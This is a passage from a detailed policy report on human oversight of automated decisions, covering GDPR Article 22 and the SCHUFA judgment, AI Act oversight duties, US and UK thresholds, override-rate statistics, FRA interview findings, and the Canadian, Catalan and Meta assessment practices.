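An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Human involvement before a decision can therefore take a system outside Article 22, while human intervention afterwards is a safeguard for systems that the article still covers.

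Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, one click by an employee is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

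### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

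A German court asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score could already be an automated decision. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the answer was yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges applied three conditions:

- There must be a decision, a concept they read broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
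- It must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed in the case of SCHUFA's scoring.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, and that was enough.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court looked at a stage before the loan officer's decision, where no person was involved, and at how closely the outcome followed from it. This avoided the difficult question of how much thought a loan officer gives to each application. An assessor can do the same with any system. In the UK's advances model, the earlier stage is the fully automated selection of claimants for a check. The dispute would then be about the effects of that selection, and whether a median delay of one day is significant for someone who has applied for an advance because they have no money. The judgment does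 not bind British courts, but an assessor can use this approach to focus on the decision that produces the disparity.

The Court also saw a risk that a narrower reading would allow Article 22 to be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how its scoring worked, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about whether German law provided one.

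The Court did not define "strongly" or set a percentage. Refusal in almost all cases met the test, but it is arguable whether a lender that turned down 70% of low scorers would meet it. The case also involved two separate companies. The bank in the LoanLens example uses its own model and could explain the score itself, so the gap that worried the Court would be smaller, but the Court's point about the score's role in the outcome would apply equally. Before rating its automation at 1, the bank should count how often officers approve applicants whose score is red.

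Article 22 of the GDPR also matters for equal treatment. When national law authorises an automated decision, the Court of Justice of the EU requires appropriate statistical methods, measures to prevent discriminatory effects, and a right to human intervention. If adding a nominal reviewer means Article 22 no longer applies, people may lose the statistical safeguards, which are more useful against unequal treatment than the right to human intervention. The GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy would still apply, but they are much less specific.

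### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments in the Council seem to have had similar doubts. Their first compromise appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the explanatory note to a second compromise in April, confirms that the second text kept the prohibition.

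The April text did loosen one exception. Its preamble would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could use this to justify refusing loans automatically, as long as applicants could contest the refusal and have a person review it. Among the four levels of automation, the bank would move from "approval before effect" to "automatic with override".

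The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position a few days later and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Talks on a final text cannot start until Parliament has agreed its position, so the original Article 22 still applies.

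### How the AI Act treats human control

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and having a human make the decision does not by itself exempt a system from that list. Human control matters when the Commission changes the list, when a provider claims an exemption, and when providers and deployers organise oversight.

#### Autonomy as one criterion among many

Article 7(2) lists what the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III. One criterion is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may cause harm. Others include how many people the system could harm, whether it could affect one group disproportionately, and how far people depend on the outcome. The possibility of an override therefore cannot cancel out the other criteria.

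Another criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the Act, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. These criteria bind the Commission, not deployers, but they are hard to reconcile with the low remediation scores in the LoanLens assessment.

#### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system used for an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider can claim this if the system is intended to:

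- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

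The seller of software that ranks job applicants could describe it as preparatory, because it runs before the recruiter has assessed anyone. The Act rules out this argument by always treating an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Ranking applicants and predicting which claimants are dishonest both fit that definition.

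This limit is harder to evade than the word "solely" in Article 22 because it depends on what the software does with the data, so adding a person to approve the results makes no difference. The weak point is that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has raised concerns about this practice. Providers must document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

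#### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

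Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III start on the same postponed date as Article 27. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the timetable in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

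Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Only providers have a duty to make overseers aware of the bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control the reviewers' workload, working environment and accountability, all of which can affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as merely one of notifying overseers. A provider might put a warning on the screen and leave the deployer to give each reviewer 400 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make over-reliance less likely.

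Enforcing that reading would be difficult. To prove over-reliance, a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and many decisions about people have no agreed right answer. A single case would also not be enough, since a reviewer who accepts one bad recommendation may just have made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that overcorrecting for automation bias could lead reviewers to reject good advice. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, so a provider could satisfy the wording of the duty without considering selective adherence.

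### Thresholds in Britain, California and New York

Other legislators have also made rights and duties depend on how much a person contributes, with different wording and consequences.

| Law | When the rules apply | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| **UK:** Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | Inform the person, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
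| **California:** privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare | Give notice before use, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |
| **New York City:** Local Law 144 | A score or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion | Commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates |

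The British reform writes the need for meaningful human involvement into statute and requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. It allows most solely automated decisions if the safeguards are in place, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data. British organisations therefore now have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, since they can often automate the decision openly. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the threshold could change again without a new Act.

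Under California's more detailed definition, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" would not qualify. But the definition sets no minimum time per case and does not require evidence that reviewers ever correct anything, so a business might try to meet it with a training record and a job description. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

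New York City's threshold is easier to stay below. The city's rules cover an employer that relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, an employer could give a software score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60%, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the recruiter's rating has more weight, the employer can argue that the law does not apply.

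Suppose the software uses the whole scale, while the recruiters, short of time, give everyone a 6 or a 7. The software can then change a candidate's total by up to 3.6 points, but the recruiter can change it by only 0.6. If two candidates' software scores differ by two points or more, those scores alone determine who ranks higher. The employer could still truthfully say that human judgement has more weight.

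This employer also avoids the annual bias audit by staying below the threshold. The audit compares how often the software selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. A process with a nominal reviewer could therefore protect equal treatment less than an openly automated one.

These thresholds offer little protection for freedom of expression. California's list of significant decisions does not include removing a post, and New York's law covers only employment. Article 22 of the GDPR might apply if a platform suspended an account that someone depended on for income, but deleting a single post would often not have a significant enough effect. For large platforms in the EU, the more relevant rule is the Digital Services Act's requirement that humans be involved in handling complaints about moderation.

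### What a reviewer needs in order to intervene

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has gone furthest in describing what separates real oversight from a formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses a dozen mistaken assumptions that organisations make, including that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person, that operators know when to step in and have the authority to do so, that oversight can make up for a poor system, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design their oversight accordingly.

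That presumption would remove much of the benefit of having a nominal reviewer, but it is not law. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, and its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of compliance. Other deployers can still use both documents to decide what evidence to collect.

The EDPS takes its conditions for effective oversight from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that overseers need causal power (the ability to act to avert the harm), enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and "fitting intentions" (wanting to reduce the risk). An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores objections by default.

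In practice, these conditions largely amount to six things that a supervisory authority or an assessor can check. The middle column of this table draws mainly on the EDPS checklist, and the last column gives examples of insufficient evidence.

| Criterion | What to look for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A written power to override a decision and to halt the whole system | An organisation chart that calls the reviewer the decision-maker |
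| Competence | Expertise in the field, training on known failures, and regular tests without the system's help | A certificate from a general course on AI |
| Time | A maximum caseload for each shift, with no other tasks during reviews | A rule that staff must review every case |
| Information | The grounds for the output in plain language, and how certain the system is | The recommendation alone |
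| A working override | Easily accessible controls that the organisation has tested with the people who use them | A button that nobody has tried |
| Freedom from penalty | No reprisals for stopping the system, and investigations that look beyond individual blame | The absence of a formal ban on overrides |

National regulators use similar criteria. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance.

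The six criteria are best read together, because a serious failure on one can make the others worthless. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they received. As the EDPS recounts, advisers had the formal authority to change a person's category. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

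Giving reviewers more information does not always improve their decisions, because a simple explanation can make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Wrong recommendations that came with short, easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. Reviewers could instead record their own judgement before they see the system's output, which would also let the organisation measure how often the output changes their minds. DWP hides risk scores from caseworkers for a similar purpose, although this leaves them without the information that the checklist recommends.

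Even a reviewer who meets all six criteria may not want to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. But managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly. Selective adherence is also a failure of intentions in this sense, though the reviewer may not be aware of it.

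### Why an override rate proves little

Time is the easiest of these criteria to check. Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker 400 flagged requests in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, without any breaks. If it takes six minutes to read a file properly, the caseworker can read 80 and has to decide the other 320 on little more than the flag. The office would need five caseworkers to read every file properly.

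An assessor can do this calculation from a staffing plan, before the system affects anyone. Whether the time is enough depends on the task. A reviewer may need no more than 72 seconds to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but may need longer to judge whether the driver has broken the law. The checklist item on workload needs the same care because it calls for a maximum caseload without naming a number, so an office with a maximum of 400 could meet this requirement.

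Organisations often cite their override rate instead, since it is easy to collect. Suppose the system proposes a yes or a no in each of the 400 cases and is wrong in 20 of them. A careful reviewer who reverses all 20 errors has the same override rate as a careless one who reverses 20 cases at random and, on average, corrects only one error.

| | Override rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions at the end |
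|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful reviewer | 5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Random overrides | 5% | 1 | 19 | 38 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but one removes all the harm and the other nearly doubles it. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, the same rate as in the table. The EDPS rightly treats this figure as a reason to examine the officers' independence, not as proof that they lack it.

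The rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose the 20 errors are all wrongful refusals, ten for British claimants and ten for foreign claimants, from groups of equal size. The reviewer corrects all ten for the British claimants and none for the foreign claimants. This halves the number of wrong decisions and reduces the total harm, but the reviewer has created a disparity, because the system made the same number of errors for each group. To detect this, an organisation has to record overrides by group and direction, and check whether they were right.

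A high override rate isn't good evidence of good oversight either. The EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not be used until it is fixed. Yet in the same checklist, the EDPS suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. Tracking it could help an organisation spot changes, but setting a target for it would give staff a reason to override good recommendations.

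Planted errors are more informative because the organisation knows the right answers. Airport security software already inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they missed one. The checklist recommends similar exercises for automated decisions, with records of how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided that the tests harm no one. A benefits office could add invented, wrongly flagged files to its normal workload. However, the invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, and they cannot show whether the system flags one group too often.

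An organisation needs to look at many decisions together to compare error rates between groups. The checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. In the office with 400 cases a day, that means 40 files a day, of which a minority making up 5% of claimants would contribute only two on average. The office would have to combine months of samples, or deliberately include more people from small groups, before it could make the comparison. It would also need to sample requests that the system let through.

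### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that better criteria are enough. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require human discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack. The evidence he reviews suggests that people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, sometimes override it when it is right, and do not reliably improve with training or explanations.

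His second argument is that when legislators rely on oversight anyway, a government agency can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This reassures the public, and the agency keeps the system without anyone having to show that it is fit for the task. If someone later suffers harm, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such workers a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control.

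The conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues support this complaint about blame. They argue that causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. A caseworker with 72 seconds per file and a manager who discourages overrides lacks at least some of these, so blaming her for a wrongful refusal would be unfair as well as unhelpful. The EDPS similarly calls for investigating root causes after a failure, which in this case would include who set the caseload and why.

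Green's argument about ability is more open to dispute. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed and cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors. They also mention a design that makes people's task more manageable. The system proposes a set of answers that very likely contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has made the combined decisions more accurate in some tasks. The method works best where there is a right answer, as in identifying an object in a picture, and may be less suited to deciding whether a post is satire.

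Green proposes replacing the reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval. The people who choose the system would therefore have to defend it before it harmed anyone, instead of leaving front-line staff to deal with its faults.

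The EDPS discusses a related idea from Johann Laux, institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers may be biased, mistaken or too close to the organisation. Laux therefore recommends written justifications for using a system, limited terms or rotation for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and access to the courts for those affected. Organisations would also publish the results of tests of their oversight and disclose whether it was genuine or only symbolic.

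An institutional committee that approves a benefits system before use cannot tell when the system later misreads one claimant's payslip, but a caseworker may be able to. Review before use and review of individual cases deal with different errors, so an organisation that needs both cannot drop one to save money. A committee may also approve whatever its agency wants, which is why Green insists on outside approval.

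Testing oversight before relying on it is probably the most practical of these proposals, because an organisation can do it without waiting for a new law. The organisation would give cases with known answers to the system alone, to staff alone, and to staff using the system under their normal workload, then compare their decisions. If staff using the system do no better than the system alone, their presence is no reason to lower the estimated risk. The bank in the LoanLens example could have run such a test before setting the likelihood of harm at 1.

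The test has to be large enough to justify the conclusion. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. To find out whether reviewers protect two groups equally well, the organisation would need about 200 cases for each group.

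## What organisations do when they assess their own systems

Organisations rarely have to publish a full assessment, so much of what outsiders know about how they do it comes from interviews. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews held between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviewees were providers, ten were deployers, five worked for organisations that were both, and twelve were experts. They discussed systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

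None of the 26 providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. One organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin described it as an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. A provider had no internal guidelines on fundamental rights because its customers had shown too little interest. One deployer using AI in employment measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes or policies.

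These 26 were not a random sample, because FRA chose systems partly for feasibility, struggled to find willing interviewees, and sometimes spoke to several people about the same system. If the sample had been random, a result of zero would make it unlikely that more than about 11% of such organisations had a structured assessment. Organisations that agreed to talk may be more careful than those that refused, so practice elsewhere could be worse. However, the duty to assess had not yet begun, and the AI Office had not yet produced its template for it. The interviews show that these habits exist in all five fields, but not how common they are. Because the interviewees were anonymous, outsiders cannot check their answers against the systems.

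Some organisations carry out these assessments. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study of privacy professionals, two participants had used the Dutch government's FRAIA, and three others did not name a method. Six of the 16 participants mentioned difficulties. One worried about "invading some other team's scope", and another thought risks to fundamental rights were even harder to measure than risks to data protection.

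### Oversight as an all-purpose safeguard

FRA found that interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a general way to reduce risk. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen their safeguards, how well these worked, or whether anyone had tested them. One provider of a system for assessing children's reading thought the system posed no risk to fundamental rights because it did not replace human judgement.

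Another interviewee argued that a system was not high-risk because its safeguards ruled out any risks. This treats residual risk as if it were inherent risk. The organisation then uses its safeguards as a reason to avoid the rules that would have made it examine whether they work.

Other interviewees were more doubtful. One, whose organisation was developing a tool to classify the health of people applying for social insurance, said an official formally makes the decision but perhaps "just presses the button" and accepts the AI's suggestion. FRA concludes that oversight cannot be the only safeguard and is not necessarily the most effective one, partly because the people doing it can be biased too.

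The interviewees did name some concrete measures. The right-hand column below adds a way in which each could fail.

| Measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system flags doubtful results for manual review | The system is confident about a wrong result, so nobody reviews it |
| The developer accepts more false positives so that staff stay alert | More people go through needless checks, or staff begin to ignore the flags |
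| A person confirms each result | Confirming becomes a routine click |
| Staff may decide not to use the system when they think it is unreliable | They do not notice that it is unreliable, or set it aside only for people they favour |
| The organisation provides training, guides and instruction videos | Staff complete the training but still lack the time to apply it |
| The organisation makes clear that staff have final responsibility | Staff get the blame for errors they had no means of finding |

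Flagging doubtful results for human review is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it can create a disparity between groups even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose a system makes 25 errors for each of two equally large groups. It flags 20 of the errors for the first group but only 10 for the second, because it is worse at detecting doubtful results for that group. After reviewers correct every flagged error, 5 errors remain for the first group and 15 for the second, although both groups started with the same number. An organisation would have to sample the unflagged results to discover this.

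Accepting more false positives affects each right differently. In a benefits office, each false positive may delay a person's payment. In the earlier example based on the UK's advances model, doubling the number of flags at the same ratio would widen the gap between the two groups from 127 people in every 1,000 to 254. On a platform where posts stay up until a moderator confirms a flag, extra flags mainly take up moderators' time. If the platform removes posts first and reviews them later, it wrongly removes a post with each extra false positive.

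Some interviewees checked for discrimination by comparing the system's output with a human evaluator's, which also depends on the quality of human judgement. If the evaluator marks children with a regional accent too harshly, a system that does the same will pass this check. DWP has the same problem when it counts a fraud flag as correct because an employee refused the payment.

### Bias gets attention and expression does not

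Every provider and deployer in education recognised that its system might be biased, as did five of the eight in public benefits. Bias was also the main concern in employment. In law enforcement, only one of the three mentioned it. FRA sees this as progress since its 2020 study, when awareness of rights other than privacy and data protection was lower. But it adds that awareness has not necessarily led to better assessments.

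The interviewees had trouble testing for what concerned them. CVs often do not state ethnicity, so a recruitment provider used nationality instead, which it admitted was a poor substitute. Another respondent said their organisation had chosen a measure of bias that was easy to explain, but warned that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

An audit can miss discrimination if it checks only for bias related to the variables a system uses. One system estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, harm themselves or attack others. Its deployer told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables. An expert said that it seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings. Both could be right if ethnic origin was not among the variables, since a model can disadvantage a group through proxies.

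In the study's tables, freedom of expression is never among the risks that providers, deployers or experts raised. FRA added it under "other potential risks" in only two fields, law enforcement and public benefits, with a brief example of a chilling effect in each. Prisoners under AI surveillance might stop voicing opinions or protesting peacefully, and people applying for benefits might express themselves less freely if AI assesses their application.

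The choice of fields partly explains this omission, because none of the systems moderated public speech. But FRA's own advice has the same gap. It recommends that every assessment cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, and then any other rights relevant to the system. An assessor who covers only the rights recommended for every assessment can finish without considering freedom of expression.

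One use in the study is a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between caseworkers and people seeking benefits. An assessor might list the risks as transcription errors and lower accuracy for people whose disability affects their speech, and judge the oversight adequate because the caseworker will read and correct each summary. But a claimant who knows she is being recorded might decide not to complain about how the office treated her. The summary would be accurate, so the caseworker's review would do nothing about her silence, even if it was adequate for the listed risks. A question such as "Could this system make people say less?" would lead the assessor to other safeguards, such as letting claimants refuse the recording without any disadvantage.

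### Systems labelled as preparatory

Under the AI Act, providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk rules because it only prepares for a human assessment. FRA warns that such a system can still influence the decision by selecting or categorising the information that people see.

Some software analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine where they come from. An expert told FRA that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. An official who does not speak the language is unlikely to notice the mistake. The provider might call the software's role preparatory because an official decides the claim, but the official would be relying on a fact that only the software had assessed. One provider of such a system first saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the system's evidence might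 influence the decision.

The label matters because an exempt system avoids the oversight rules that might have exposed this problem. Its provider does not have to design it for effective human oversight under Article 14, and its deployer does not have to write an FRIA. The Act's rule on profiling may prevent some of these tools from qualifying for the exemption, but the provider also makes that judgement first. Interviewees who worked on the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. When FRA published its study, the Act also kept the details of exemptions in asylum and law enforcement out of the public register. The agency wants the European Commission to interpret the exemption narrowly and to delete any condition that providers abuse.

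A second asylum tool searches asylum hearings for details that officials should pass to the security authorities. The provider saw no possible impact on the right to asylum, because the tool does not influence the asylum decision. A deployer said that the security authorities never report back and called the process "a one-way ticket". Without feedback, the asylum office cannot learn how many of the people it reported were harmless, or how well its staff stopped mistaken reports.

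### A Canadian assessment with spot checks

Readers can examine the answers in Canada's published assessments. Employment and Social Development Canada assessed a model that sorts requests to recalculate employment insurance benefits. About 300,000 requests arise each year, and more than 1.7 million arose during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officers can then concentrate on the files with a predicted change, while the department closes the others.

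The department describes this as partial automation that supports an officer. But when the system closes a file, the model's prediction normally determines the outcome. The assessment put the system at Level I, where "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement". Staff can override the system, and they log each override. The department also relies on "randomized manual spot checks" of files with no predicted change, and officers do the full recalculation if a claimant asks about the file.

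The only performance figure the assessment cites is the model's accuracy in recognising files that need no change, which Employment and Social Development Canada puts at 90%. This could mean that 90% of the files labelled "no change" really need no change, in which case one closed file in ten is wrong. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of all the files that need no change, in which case the figure does not show how many people in the closed files should have received more money.

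Suppose the first meaning is correct and the department closes 100,000 files, of which 10,000 are wrong. If officers check a random 1%, they will review 1,000 files and find about 100 errors. That is a good way to estimate the error rate, but about 9,900 errors will remain unless the department reopens other files. The assessment does not state the sample size or what error rate would lead the department to stop. Claimants can also prompt a recalculation, but someone who does not suspect an underpayment has little reason to ask.

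The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and gave the same rating for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It explained both ratings by saying that the model will reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. It used the same two sentences to answer six different questions. They describe a benefit to the service but don't address who might lose money. The department had a process for testing its data for bias but did not publish it, and it had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups.

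Human oversight did not lower this system's risk rating. The override and the log accounted for three of its 29 mitigation points, and these points left the risk score unchanged at 30. The rating was low because the department had judged the inherent risk to be low. That judgement may well be reasonable for files where nothing is at stake, but the department itself identified underpaying a claimant as the worst case, and its evidence does not show how rare that is.

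### The Catalan method and its four cases

The Catalan Data Protection Authority instead developed an assessment method together with organisations that use AI. In *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) present the method and the cases in which they applied it. Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin led the project, and his co-authors come from two Catalan universities, the bank CaixaBank and a city council. The cases, which DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025) summarises, concern education, worker management, access to healthcare and welfare services.

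Mantelero and colleagues call for an assessment even when a person makes the decision. They raise concerns about accuracy and about how people interact with the system, both when decisions are fully automated and when AI supports a person. They also want assessors to establish the level of risk before and after adopting safeguards, because only the comparison can show that a safeguard has worked. The LoanLens assessment lacked this comparison. The comparison still depends on good evidence, because an assessor could enter an optimistic guess for the risk that remains after safeguards.

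The method does not allow a single overall score. A system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression does not have a medium impact, because one right cannot compensate for another. This rule would stop a platform from using good privacy practices to offset removing too much content. The rule cannot help if the assessor never identifies freedom of expression as a relevant right, and Mantelero and colleagues accept that no questionnaire can cover every issue. They regard the assessment as work for experts, not laypeople.

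In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan authority, Mantelero said that the cases were meant to verify that the model worked in real situations, and that it did. DigiMed concludes more specifically that people with a suitable background can complete the first round with limited effort and without a long checklist. This is useful evidence against the complaint that such assessments are too burdensome, but the ease of completing an assessment doesn't show whether the human reviewers in a welfare office or a hospital catch the system's errors.

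### When the assessment itself is automated

One deployer in education suggested to FRA that the EU could offer an AI service that interviews the people carrying out a risk analysis, analyses their answers and provides an assessment. Meta has introduced something similar for its own products. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its internal risk assessments. Their sources were internal documents and current and former employees.

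These reviews cover changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including updates to algorithms and to the ways people can share content. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. It can still choose to have a human review, for example if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

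Meta told Allyn and Bond that it wanted to streamline decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. The internal documents suggest a wider scope, since Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which includes violent content and falsehoods. Decisions and oversight for users in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

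Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, so the people who now decide whether to request a human review have a reason not to. A former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create higher risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, arguing that people can only do so much in a given time and that automation could reduce duplicated work, provided humans check it.

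Early review is important for both equal treatment and freedom of expression. A change to a ranking algorithm could affect millions of people at once by making posts in one dialect less visible or discouraging lawful discussion of a sensitive subject. Before launch, a reviewer can still ask how the change will affect different groups and request a test.

The critics have not shown that the old reviews were good at finding such problems. One former employee told Allyn and Bond that outside scrutiny of new products "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously", which suggests that the human assessors missed some risks or that the company overruled them. Meta could compare the two methods by giving past projects with known harms to the automated system and to experienced reviewers who had not worked on them. If the system found as many harms as the reviewers, the case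 for automating routine reviews would be much stronger. But the test would have to use questionnaires answered as the product teams would have answered them before launch, because a team that has overlooked a risk is unlikely to mention it.

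## Experiments on whether human reviewers stop discrimination

Researchers can have three groups of people assess the same applicants, one without AI, one with a fair AI and one with a biased AI, then compare their choices. An organisation's own records rarely allow this comparison, because they don't show what staff who already use a system would have decided without it.

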